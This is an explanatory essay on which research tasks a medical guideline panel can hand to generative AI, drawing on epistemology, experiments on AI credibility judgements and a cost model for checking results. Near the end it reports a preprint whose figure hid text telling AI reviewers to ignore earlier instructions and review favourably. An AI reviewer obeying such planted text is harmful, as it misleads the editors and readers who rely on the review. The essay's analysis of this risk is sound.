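# Which epistemic functions can be delegated to generative AI, and which must stay with people or institutions

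## Epistemic functions and what it means to delegate one

An epistemic function is a distinct task in finding something out, such as searching for evidence, checking a calculation or deciding whether to accept a claim. People now delegate many of these tasks to generative AI, meaning systems built on language models that produce text, code or other content. An example is the easiest way to discuss which tasks they can safely delegate and which must stay with a person or an institution.

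Suppose a medical guideline panel of a dozen or so doctors, statisticians and patients must decide whether to recommend a drug, and a health service will act on what they write. To use arbitrary numbers, a database search returns 10,000 abstracts (one-paragraph summaries of research papers), of which 100 matter for the decision, but nobody knows in advance which ones. At a minute per abstract, one person would need about 167 hours to read them all, or a little over four working weeks. The panel might want to give the abstracts to an AI system, but that could mean many different things.

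### The separate jobs

| Function | What it consists in | In the panel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Fixing what the inquiry should find out, and for whom | Does the drug prevent deaths, or only improve a blood test? Compared with a placebo, or with the current treatment? |
| Searching | Locating material that might bear on the question | Writing the query that returns the 10,000 abstracts |
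| Screening and summarising | Separating what bears on the question from what does not, and condensing it | Finding the 100 abstracts and extracting their results |
| Proposing hypotheses | Suggesting explanations or possibilities worth testing | Perhaps the drug works only in younger patients |
| Inferring | Drawing a conclusion from the evidence | Pooling the trials into one estimate of the effect |
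| Estimating probability | Putting a figure on how likely a claim is, given the evidence | An 85% chance that the benefit is real |
| Checking | Finding out whether a result is right | Rereading a sample of the discarded abstracts |
| Abstaining | Withholding an answer because the evidence does not warrant one | Making no recommendation for pregnant women, because the trials included too few |
| Setting the acceptance threshold | Choosing the probability a claim must reach before anyone acts on it, in view of what each possible error would cost | Demanding 95% rather than 80%, because the drug has a rare fatal side effect |
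| Accepting or asserting | Taking a claim as a basis for action, or putting it forward as true | Voting to recommend the drug |
| Certifying | Giving a claim a standing on which others can rely without repeating the work | Issuing the guideline in the health service's name |
| Answering for and correcting the result | Giving reasons on demand, bearing the consequences of failure and putting the error right | Replying to a doctor whose patient came to harm, and withdrawing the recommendation if need be |

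These functions don't follow a strict order. A failed check sends the panel back to searching, and a good hypothesis can reopen the question. The list could also be divided more finely. Each function on it could go to a different person, and some that look alike in practice are separate. For example, estimating a probability is separate from setting the threshold for acting on it. Two panels may agree that the chance of a real benefit is 85% but reach different decisions because one will act at 80% and the other wants 95%. Similarly, a graduate student can check the pooled estimate as well as anyone, but she cannot certify it, because certifying requires an office that other people recognise.

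Sorting by function gives different results from sorting by occupation. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, foresee AI systems as scientists, historians, journalists, archivists and educators, among others. Their AI scientist would design and run experiments, generate and test hypotheses, and update its discipline's knowledge base. This work covers at least four or five functions in the table, so a yes or no to "AI scientists" would have to apply to all of them at once.

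The practice of splitting work into functions before deciding what to automate predates language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can be automated to any degree, so a panel could automate the acquisition of abstracts almost completely and the decision hardly at all. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design mainly by its effects on the people who remain in the system (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill), and secondarily by the machine's reliability. Their stages cover the middle of the table fairly well but have no obvious place for choosing the question, setting the threshold, certifying the result or answering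 for it, presumably because in a cockpit or control room someone has settled those matters before the shift begins.

### Why relying on others is normal

Handing over parts of an inquiry seems unobjectionable in itself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

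Hardwig argues that a belief can be rational even when the believer relies on someone else for the evidence. In his formula, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a proposition, p. B's reasons support the claim that A has done the necessary inquiry, but they do not strengthen the case for p itself, so a chain of reliance has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Hardwig's main argument for accepting this is that if only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, members of a culture would become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew. Laypeople cannot avoid relying on experts by vetting them, because vetting one expert means asking others.

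Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the collaboration then measured about 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind it wanted. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was produced. He leaves readers to choose between two conclusions. Either people can know things "vicariously", without holding the evidence, or the knower in such a case is the whole community and not any single member.

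The formula still makes sense with an AI system in A's place, but B's good reason was that A had conducted the inquiry, and this is harder to establish for some systems than for others. If a system has opened all 10,000 abstracts, a log records this, and a person can check the evidence in the abstracts. If a chatbot answers the panel's question from its training alone, it is much harder to say what inquiry took place or who ultimately holds the evidence. Marchal and colleagues, who adopt Hardwig's idea of dependence, point out that AI agents will also get information from other AI agents, which makes the chain of dependence longer. But a layperson can still consult A's record of being right, even without understanding A's reasons. People consult such records for surgeons and weather forecasts, and they can do so for software.

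Hardwig wrote about one person relying on another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should divide work among its members, and found that choices that are sensible for each member can be bad for the community. In his hypothetical example, chemists have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. They all choose method 1 because they agree it gives an individual the better chance of success, but the community would have done better if some had used method 2.

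Kitcher's algebra shows when a community does better by splitting its workers between two methods than by putting them all on one. The chance that a method succeeds with n workers is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most that chance could ever be and k measures how quickly it rises as workers are added. If at most one of the methods can succeed, a community of N workers does best by assigning n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k of them to method 1. With made-up values of 100 chemists, k = 0.02, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the best split is 67 chemists on method 1 and 33 on method 2. The chance of finding the structure is then about 59%, against 52% if everyone works on method 1. The review article *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013) traces many of the benefits in this and later models to differences among the inquirers.

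Some functions are institutionally distributed, meaning that their results count only because several people in separate roles took part, so one person or machine doing the job well is not enough. Certifying the guideline is an example. If the same person wrote, reviewed and issued the recommendation, the health service's name on the cover would give readers little reason to trust it.

### What delegation hands over

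To delegate an epistemic function is to hand over the work of it, with or without the authority to settle its result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, pack more into the word. For these researchers at Google DeepMind, delegation properly done is a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and makes roles, limits and intentions clear. They set it apart from merely cutting a task into pieces, and from calling a routine piece of software. (They also list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on whether to delegate it, such as how easily someone can verify the outcome or undo it.) As a standard for a well-run handover this seems right. As a description of what people do it is too strict, because the things on their list so often travel separately:

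- **Work** is the performance of the function.
- **Authority** is the right to settle its result, so that the result stands without anyone else's agreement.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to do the job properly, or to see to it that somebody does.
- **Accountability** is the obligation to give reasons for the result, to bear consequences if it fails and to correct it.

The panel might delegate only the work of screening to an AI system, which marks each abstract as in or out, and have two members check every mark. It might also delegate authority, by a rule that nobody reviews the abstracts the system excludes. Responsibility for the quality of the screening could lie with the panel's librarian or, by contract, with the firm that sells the system. Under any of these arrangements, the panel still owes the health service and its patients an explanation if the recommendation turns out to be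 wrong. Philosophers and lawyers dispute whether an AI system could itself bear responsibility or accountability, or could only fill a role whose holder ought to bear them.

Economists who study firms distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A manager who approves every proposal from a better-informed subordinate has formal authority but almost no real authority. Overload and urgency make this more likely, as does the time it takes to learn enough to overrule someone.

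Say the AI system discards 9,700 abstracts and passes on 300. The panel has kept the right to reinstate any abstract it likes. If no member ever opens the 9,700, the system has real authority over 97% of the pile, whatever the rules of procedure provide. Over the other 300 the members have both kinds of authority, since they read every one and can throw it out. One and the same handover can thus leave real control in different places for different abstracts, and the abstracts that the system wrongly discarded are the ones nobody looks at. (Law on automated decisions has to deal with the same gap between the person who signs and whoever or whatever decides.)

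Delegation occurs when the recipient has to settle something that the delegator left open. Someone who reads a thermometer delegates nothing, because they chose the question, the maker fixed the scale, and the temperature determines the reading. Delegation is a matter of degree. A panel that asks for "the studies that matter" without saying what makes a study matter leaves a good deal open. A query for every paper with a drug's name in the title leaves almost nothing open, so it is closer to reading a thermometer.

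In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues class beliefs that people get from a language model as instrumental beliefs, like those from a thermometer, but treat them as a special case. Users can ask the model follow-up questions and challenge its answers. The model also produces a whole text from a very short prompt, so it does far more of the work than, for example, a word processor does. They had the ChatGPT of 2023 in mind, and the point applies even more to systems that now carry out long tasks from one instruction.

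Believing testimony also differs from delegating. A panel member who reads in a journal that a trial found fewer deaths takes the investigators' word for a result she never asked them for. When a panel commissions a summary and then believes it, the panel first delegates and then accepts testimony. Either step can go wrong without the other, since the panel may pick a poor summariser or may trust a good one on a point beyond the summariser's competence. An AI system's output may not count as testimony, because somebody ordinarily vouches for testimony. Marchal and colleagues report that some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions of the human kind.

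Of these arrangements, offloading memory delegates the least. If the panel stores its 100 abstracts in a database, it already knows what they contain, and the database only keeps them for retrieval. A note-keeping program that also condenses old notes or ranks them by relevance is summarising and screening, and its users may not have noticed that they delegated those functions too.

### What is at the receiving end

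A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. In training, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The economist Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares this to autoregressive models that forecast prices from past prices. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that satisfy a marking scheme, and they let it generate lengthy intermediate reasoning before it answers. A retrieval step can add documents to the model's input, so that it can draw on them as well as on what it learned in training. In the agents of 2026, the model can also output a command, such as a database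 query or a piece of code. Software executes the command and returns the result to the model as new input, and this repeats until the task is finished. Given the panel's question, an agent can write the query, open the abstracts, run a program that pools the trials and draft a recommendation. One instruction may therefore delegate half the functions in the table without anyone having decided on each of them.

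An agent can also pass parts of the job to other agents, which Tomašev and colleagues count as delegation too. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberating. They argue that current systems comply with any instruction that does not trigger a safety filter. A slight misreading of the original request can therefore pass through a long chain of agents, because none of them has reason to question it. If the first agent takes "benefit" to mean a better blood test, every later agent may work on the wrong question, even if it makes no mistakes of its own.

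### Where the question comes from, and three ways to answer it

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, December 2025) concludes by calling for research to determine "which epistemic functions can be meaningfully delegated to generative systems" and which have to stay with people or be spread over an institution. The paper leaves this work to others and does not sort the functions itself. In the same month, Granata (2025) argued in *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge* that when a model has helped with scientific research, the authors should state which epistemic functions people initiated, which ones machines augmented, and how people kept responsibility for interpretation and error.

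There are broadly three kinds of answer. The first depends on what the system is, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the strictest version. They argue that a language model samples likely continuations of a text without forming beliefs or weighing evidence, and they identify seven "fault lines" along which it departs from human judgement. Better scores do not solve the problem they describe, because even when the text is accurate, people are still accepting plausible text in place of an evaluation that nobody has carried out. On this view, people could presumably delegate searching and drafting to AI, but not accepting a claim, however good the systems became.

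Another kind is based on how well the system performs. Marchal and colleagues lean this way. They set aside whether AI systems have beliefs and define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and acts on the information environment that people share. They appeal to the reliabilist tradition in philosophy, which holds that a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. For the panel, evaluating screening then means measuring how many of the 100 the system finds and how many useless abstracts it includes. The approach works best where there is a right answer to score against. It is much less useful for choosing the acceptance threshold, since no test set will show whether 80% or 95% was correct.

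The third kind of answer depends on who is accountable for the result. Granata takes this view when he demands that responsibility stay with people and stay visible. Quattrociocchi and colleagues partly share it, since their proposals for high-stakes settings include human review with clearly specified accountability. Most writers mix the kinds of answer, and there is nothing wrong with that. A panel that took this third view could delegate nearly all of the work, provided its members could still explain the recommendation and correct it. The difficulty is the one about real authority, because a member who signs 9,700 exclusions without reading them is formally accountable but can't give reasons for them.

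These answers can differ even for a simple function. Suppose the AI system finds 97 of the 100 abstracts and a pair of human screeners finds 92, so the system performs better. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept both figures and still object that nobody had judged the abstracts. Someone concerned mainly with accountability would first want to know which member of the panel would explain why the system missed three abstracts.

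## The argument that language models do not judge

The objection that nobody has judged the abstracts rests on a longer argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

- Judgement consists of certain processes, such as perceiving a situation, reasoning about causes, monitoring one's own uncertainty and committing oneself to a conclusion in view of what is at stake.
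- Language models lack these processes.
- A model whose answers match people's judgements still lacks them.
- Some functions need judgement, and a right answer alone is not enough.
- So nobody can legitimately hand those functions over to a language model.

The paper never quite states that some functions need more than a right answer. It comes closest when it warns against letting models replace human judgement while they lack the capacities that would make the replacement legitimate. Without the premise that a right answer is sometimes not enough, the argument shows only that models reach their answers differently from people.

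### Seven fault lines and a walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with what a language model does at that point. They call each difference a fault line. The examples in the last column are theirs.

| Fault line | People | Language models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perceive a shared situation, with faces and tones of voice | Start from text | Reading a threat in a transcript as a neutral remark |
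| Parsing | See objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens | Splitting "therapist" into "the rapist" |
| Experience | Remember events, and have an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds | Use statistical associations between words | Accepting a physical impossibility because texts describe it |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own | Refusing to let a woman be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepting her torture |
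| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations | Doing much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causes |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an output | Inventing facts with confidence |
| Value | Commit themselves, with something at stake | Predict the next token | Defending a claim only by generating more plausible text |

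The parsing row compares a model's first mechanical step with something people achieve only after a lot of processing, since a retina does not deliver objects and intentions either. If the model goes on to answer correctly about the therapist, the odd split of the word did no harm. Causality, metacognition and value matter more for delegation, because inferring, abstaining and accepting a claim seem to depend on them directly.

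The paper supports the whole list by describing an answer produced by next-token sampling as a random walk on a graph. The points on the graph are tokens, and the weight on the line to each possible next token is that token's probability given the text so far, P(w_{t+1} | w_1, …, w_t).

Suppose an AI assistant working for the guideline panel has written "The trial found that the drug reduced". To use made-up numbers, the model might give "mortality" a probability of 0.6 of being the next word, "pain" 0.3, and all other words a combined 0.1. A setting called temperature can make these probabilities more or less even, but it has no connection with what the trial found. The model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by drawing each word from such probabilities. The paper therefore treats hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in fact) as normal operation, and a "conclusion"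 as merely the point where the model stops generating text. On this view, more data and more parameters only improve the model's estimates of which text is likely.

### Epistemia

The paper uses the term "epistemia" for a condition in which the plausibility of a text replaces evaluation of its claims. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer, which the user can get without weighing anything. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish epistemia from automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated advice too much. Describing trust as excessive implies that the system could in principle deserve some trust, and they deny that a system without beliefs could.

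They argue that the harm occurs even if the assistant's summary of the 100 relevant abstracts is right in every detail and the panel bases its vote on it. They expect the problem to get worse as the systems improve, since a more persuasive answer makes it easier to skip the evaluation.

It is unclear whether this harm comes from the models' architecture or from how people interpret them. The paper calls Epistemia an architectural phenomenon, not a psychological quirk, but in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". If the architecture is the cause, the panel has the problem whenever it uses a model for an evaluative task, but if interpretation is the cause, members can avoid it by treating the summary as a draft and comparing it with the trials. The paper's remedies fit the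 interpretation account better. For example, it recommends that organisations disclose which epistemic functions a system did not perform, and that users check answers in proportion to the stakes.

### The experiment with news outlets

The main experimental evidence comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), in which Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, asked six models to label news outlets as reliable or unreliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, Deepseek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received the text of an outlet's homepage but no definition of reliability. The team compared the models' labels for 2,286 English-language outlets with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against fixed criteria. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

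The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, with GPT-4o mini wrongly rating 32% of them as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with those of the centre or left. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects correlations in the training data rather than partisan preference. Extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in that data, so the models may associate legitimate right-leaning journalism with misinformation.

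The team then gave models only an outlet's web address. On the F1 score, which combines the share of an outlet type that a system finds with the share of its labels that are right (1 is perfect), Gemini fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT from 0.79 to 0.77. So most of the performance didn't depend on reading the page. Loru and colleagues take this as a hint that models recall associations and do not evaluate content. But a media editor could also sort hundreds of newspapers by name, from knowledge of their records, and most people would call that informed judgement. The practical worry is that a label that comes mostly from memory will be out of date if a respectable outlet changes hands and starts inventing stories, even though the system appears to have read today's homepage.

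A second experiment compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, running as a chain of agents, with people who followed the same procedure. One agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them, two more downloaded each outlet's homepage and up to two articles, five others each scored one criterion from 1 to 5, and a final agent gave a verdict. Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in assessing credibility did the same by hand for six outlets each. The two sets of results overlap for 27 Italian outlets.

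The people were about as likely to approve an outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable as one it rated reliable. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but had trouble recognising reliable ones, and they rejected 77% of the outlets that people had approved. Both groups gave the most weight to factual accuracy. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look at, while people gave more weight to professional writing and emotive language.

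This is weak evidence that people judge and models only approximate judgement. Loru and colleagues say that the participants often relied on surface cues. They also suggest that people who ranked accuracy first were probably deliberating about content, and that the model was following word associations, but both made the same choice and the experiment did not observe how either made it. The popular article overstates the evidence. It reports a comparison of 50 people with six models, and says that people appealed to external facts, past events and experience. The published comparison involved one model, and the participants gave scores and a yes-or-no answer.

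The uneven errors across the political spectrum are better evidence that the process matters. A high average hid a class of cases where a shortcut failed, and someone who knew how the system worked might have predicted where it would fail. But this is a reason to measure reliability separately for each kind of case, which is compatible with delegating the work.

On some tasks, language models' answers don't even match people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models with people on yes-or-no judgements of whether a persuasive message changes a belief. The models disagreed with the human labels in 41.1% to 46.1% of cases, and the best model achieved less than a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. They would therefore make poor substitutes for human participants in a study of persuasion.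 The result doesn't show how often they are wrong about drugs or newspapers, because a person who isn't persuaded by an argument hasn't made a mistake.

### Does a walk on a graph exclude a model of the world?

The random-walk description is accurate, but it leaves out how the model computes the probabilities. When a calculator program prints "17 × 23 = 391" one character at a time, its output is also a path through a graph, with every transition at probability 1, but the program still multiplies to get the answer.

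This omission matters because the graph is so large. The next token depends on the whole context, so a table of transitions would need an entry for every possible context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible contexts. No training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The network therefore has to compute probabilities for contexts that were not in its training text, and it could do so in many ways. For example, it could predict the next move in a written chess game by keeping track of where the pieces are.

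*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies reporting that language models represent space and time, and that true and false statements form a linear structure in their internal representations. Researchers usually look for such structure by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something like a city's location or whether a statement is true from the numbers inside the network. This evidence counts against the claim that models contain no internal difference between true and false continuations, but it does not show that a model uses the difference when it writes. To test that, researchers change the internal numbers and check whether the output changes. Other studies cited in the paper report steering models in this way, including their preferences about risk.

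Quattrociocchi and colleagues also predict how models will perform on some of the fault lines. They expect models to misread sarcasm and to lose track of other people's beliefs in situations where young children succeed. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a study that gave three models a set of such tests, in 15 sessions each, and compared them with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on irony, hints and a test called "strange stories", matched them on false beliefs, and did worse only at recognising a faux pas. The paper also summarises a study in which six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

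Written tests leave out tone of voice, and similar questions may have appeared in the models' training data. The fault-lines paper also cites a review which found that irony and sarcasm detection is often unreliable in noisy, real conversation. So these scores don't establish that a model understands a joke as people do. But they make it hard to argue that a model fails the task and therefore lacks the relevant process.

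The premise about people needs evidence too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which tested 25 language models and human participants on everyday knowledge, argues that people and models share mechanisms in this kind of reasoning. If so, the seven stages describe human judgement at its best, not what people usually do. But the study's task, choosing the more likely of two ways to fill a blank, is far simpler than a guideline panel's work, and people and models may share less when experts deliberate for weeks.

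Tool use complicates the claims about grounding and causality. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard retrieval, tools and external memory as partial remedies that make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". That is plausible for a chatbot that adds references to an answer it would have given anyway, but less so for an agent that writes a program to pool the trials, runs it, gets an error message and corrects the program. The agent has revised its first attempt using evidence from outside the model. An agent with access to a laboratory or a simulation could also change one factor and record what follows, which is the standard way to separate causes from correlations. This kind of correction works only for mistakes that the environment can reveal, such as a division by zero, and running the program won't reveal that the panel has chosen the wrong patients to worry about.

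The metacognition row contains the most absolute claim, that people can refrain from judging whereas models must predict. One reply is that no finite reasoner has certainty, so people and AI systems both need some rule for turning uncertain evidence into action. The consequences of past mistakes largely set and correct this rule in people, while statistical patterns do so in models. A system that drafts ten answers, compares them and sends the case to a doctor when they conflict still outputs tokens at every step. But the referral gives the panel what it needs from an abstention, provided the signal is well calibrated, which can be measured.

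### Beliefs and epistemic agency

Philosophers disagree about whether a system believes anything, even if it has a detailed internal model of the world. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that one can trust an informant as one trusts a person only if the informant presents what they believe to be true. In his view, generative AI cannot meet this condition because it imitates human thought without understanding the language it produces. He compares it to a thermometer rather than a liar, because a liar has beliefs to hide. He describes this view as the general consensus, with some dissent. He leaves open whether a later kind of AI could meet the condition, but he doubts that agents will, because developers build them on the same generative models.

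Marchal and colleagues cite Fricker (2025) and Freiman and Miller (2020) on the sceptical side. They avoid the dispute by distinguishing a narrow sense of epistemic agency from a broad one. In the narrow sense, an epistemic agent changes its own beliefs by reflecting on and questioning them. In the broad sense, it changes things outside itself, for example by adding to a shared body of knowledge or altering how people evaluate evidence. They define an epistemic AI agent using only the broad sense, with goals such as acquiring information or avoiding error.

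This definition of an epistemic agent suits a regulator who wants to know which systems could distort public knowledge, and a system can meet it without having beliefs. Meeting it does not show that a system is entitled to settle a question, because a program that floods an encyclopaedia with errors while pursuing some epistemic goal would also qualify. For delegation, the dispute about whether systems have beliefs matters mainly where a function consists in taking a stand. People can use a search tool without knowing whether it believes that an abstract is relevant. But if accepting a recommendation requires believing it, or at least being committed to it, then whether a system can do either is central to whether that task can be delegated.

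### Reliability as a reply

According to reliabilism, a model's answers can warrant belief even if the model does not judge. On this view, for which Marchal and colleagues cite the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 work, a belief's warrant depends on how often the kind of process that produced it leads to the truth. Suppose a panel member asks the system whether an abstract reports deaths and believes the answer. Her belief is justified if this way of forming beliefs is usually right. The seven missing processes would then matter only so far as their absence makes the answers less accurate.

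Reliabilists have to choose which class of cases to use when measuring a model's accuracy. A model's record looks respectable on "news outlets" but worse on "reliable right-leaning outlets", and a verdict about a reliable right-leaning outlet belongs to both classes. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects anyone who relies on an accuracy figure. The panel can ask for results on the narrowest class that resembles its own case and still contains enough examples to measure accuracy.

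Pritchard grants that generative AI may be reliable in this statistical sense but denies that this is enough. He also requires safety, meaning that the right outcome could not easily have failed to occur. His example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. No sensible person would trust it, despite its record. He concludes that generative AI is an unsafe source, so trusting it does not lead to knowledge.

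A screening system would have the same defect if it scored 99% with the panel's exact instructions but 60% when someone reworded them slightly, because each right answer under the original wording could easily have been wrong. The panel can discover this by rewording the instructions and running the system again, so much of what Pritchard asks for is reliability across small variations as well as across cases. Some uses will pass such a test and others will fail, so a verdict on generative AI in general is too coarse for deciding what to delegate. For example, when an agent passes extracted numbers to a fixed statistical program, the pooled estimate could not easily have come out differently, although the agent may still have extracted the wrong numbers.

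Pritchard also describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the adviser without trusting him. The panel could rely on an AI system in the same way, even if it has no beliefs.

### A source that is always right and never judges

These positions differ most sharply over a source that is always right but never judges. Pritchard discusses a human approximation from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution very well because her job requires it, though she believes none of it. Pritchard thinks that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, and that they would still feel betrayed if they found out. Although the teacher does not accept what she teaches, she passes on the conclusions of biologists who did judge the evidence. A language model also draws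 on text by people who judged, but it mixes their work with text by people who didn't, and no examining board has approved the result.

Suppose no biologists are involved, and the panel instead has a sealed box that answers yes or no when asked whether a drug prevents deaths. By stipulation the box is never wrong, but it has no beliefs, weighs no evidence and gives no explanations. If the panel ignored the box and relied on its own deliberation, it would sometimes recommend useless drugs and reject good ones, and patients would die. It is hard to see how any value in the panel weighing the evidence for itself could justify those deaths. So the premise that a right answer is not enough looks false for the plain factual question of whether a drug prevents deaths.

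A real panel cannot know that the box is never wrong, so it has to rely on the box's record. If the box has answered n independent test questions without an error, the panel can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 questions and 0.1% after 3,000. The panel then no longer has to judge each answer, but people still have to judge the test. They need trial results for those 300 drugs to score the box's answers, and they have to decide whether the new drug is similar enough for the record to apply.

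This also limits the claim that Epistemia persists when answers are accurate. Members who have examined the box's record have evaluated the source, as Hardwig's layperson does with an expert. They have reasons for their belief and would notice if the record got worse. Members who believe the box because its answers sound authoritative have evaluated neither the answer nor the source. If the drug works, they are lucky, and they would have believed a worse box just as readily. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right to call this a harm even when no error results. But the harm comes from how people use the source, and it can be avoided without changing what is inside the box.

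### Which functions the argument reaches

Suppose that every premise is sound after all. The panel could still delegate searching, drafting and proposing hypotheses, so long as somebody evaluates the results before anything depends on them. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi himself recommends models for drafting, summarising, recombining and exploring ideas. Colangelo and Galli (2026), in *The sophist in the server*, show both the use and the danger. They asked a model to explain a biological puzzle and then to argue the opposite, and it did both with equal confidence. For someone collecting hypotheses, this is convenient. For someone deciding which to accept, a fluent case counts for very little if an equally fluent case against was available on request. (A barrister can also argue either side and still know which is stronger, so the anecdote does not prove that the model had no way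 to tell.)

How far the argument applies to screening depends on how people use the output. Quattrociocchi and colleagues separate uses in which the output assists people from uses in which it becomes the decision procedure. The AI system assists if two members check every mark, but if nobody opens the 9,700 abstracts it discards, its output determines what the evidence is and the argument applies in full. Similarly, only part of inferring requires judgment. Statistical software can pool trials without judging, but someone has to decide whether the trials are similar enough to pool.

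The strict view is harder to defend when one model checks another. If no language model evaluates anything, the second model adds no evaluation, even if it catches eight in ten of the first model's errors. The panel would still have good reason to use it. At most, the argument justifies requiring that people have tested the checking system and can still overrule it.

The argument that language models do not judge is strongest when applied to setting the acceptance threshold, accepting the recommendation, certifying it and taking responsibility for it. A box that reliably answered factual questions would not help with these, because there is no correct answer to how many deaths from a rare side effect are tolerable. A panel with such a box could stop arguing about whether the drug prevents deaths, but it would still have to vote on whether to recommend the drug. Whether such a commitment requires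 a personal stake in the outcome is another dispute about values.

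## Accuracy and the cost of checking

Searching, screening and pooling trials have right answers, even if voting on a recommendation does not. When the panel delegates one of these three functions, it needs some reason to think the result is right. The reason may be the system's record of accuracy on similar cases, or a check of the particular result, such as rereading the trial report from which the system took a number.

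Once somebody has compiled a system's track record, using it takes no extra work per case, but it supports a new result only if the new case resembles the old ones. People can also check each result directly, even if the system has no track record, but this takes time in every case and helps only if the checker would notice an error.

### When a record stops applying

A reliability figure is an average over a particular mix of cases. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system extracts the number of deaths correctly from 99% of ordinary trial reports, but from only 70% of reports on trials in which many patients switched treatment halfway. If 5% of the reports in the test are of this difficult kind, the system scores 97.6%. If half the reports on the panel's drug are difficult, the same system will score 84.5%. The panel could correct for this by weighting the two figures by its own mix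 of reports, but only if the people who ran the test separated the results for the two kinds.

A developer may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the record then describes software the panel no longer uses.

People also deliberately change the cases that AI has to judge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint in which one figure contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to ignore earlier instructions and review the paper favourably. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph. An AI reviewer's record on papers written before anyone thought of this trick, even an excellent one, can't be used to predict how well it will review papers that use it.

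Checks partly depend on records too. The panel relies on a member's rereading because people who reread a report usually notice a wrong number, and there are records of how often they do.

### What delegating costs

Let r be the system's accuracy, c the cost of checking one result, d the share of errors that the check catches, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. An error does damage only if the system makes it and the check misses it, so the expected cost of delegating one task is

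c + (1 − r)(1 − d)L

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and a person who charges 10 for the same task is right 95% of the time. A check costs 2 and an uncaught error costs 1,000, in any unit. This example ignores the cost of running the system, which is often small.

| Arrangement | Work and checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, check catches 80% of errors | 2 | 20 | 22 |
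| AI system, check catches 30% of errors | 2 | 70 | 72 |
| AI system, no check | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Person, no check | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Person, check catches 80% of errors | 12 | 10 | 22 |

Delegating with a good check has a total cost of 22, about a third of the 60 for an unchecked person. With a poor check, the total for delegating rises to 72. Delegating breaks even with the unchecked person when the check catches 42% of errors. A person whose work gets the same good check also has a total of 22 (last row), so the low total in this example comes more from the check than from the AI system.

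The cost of an error matters as much as accuracy. If an uncaught error cost 100 instead of 1,000, the panel could skip the check, because relying on the unchecked system would cost 10 and relying on the person would cost 15. Once an error costs more than 200, the person is cheaper than the unchecked system.

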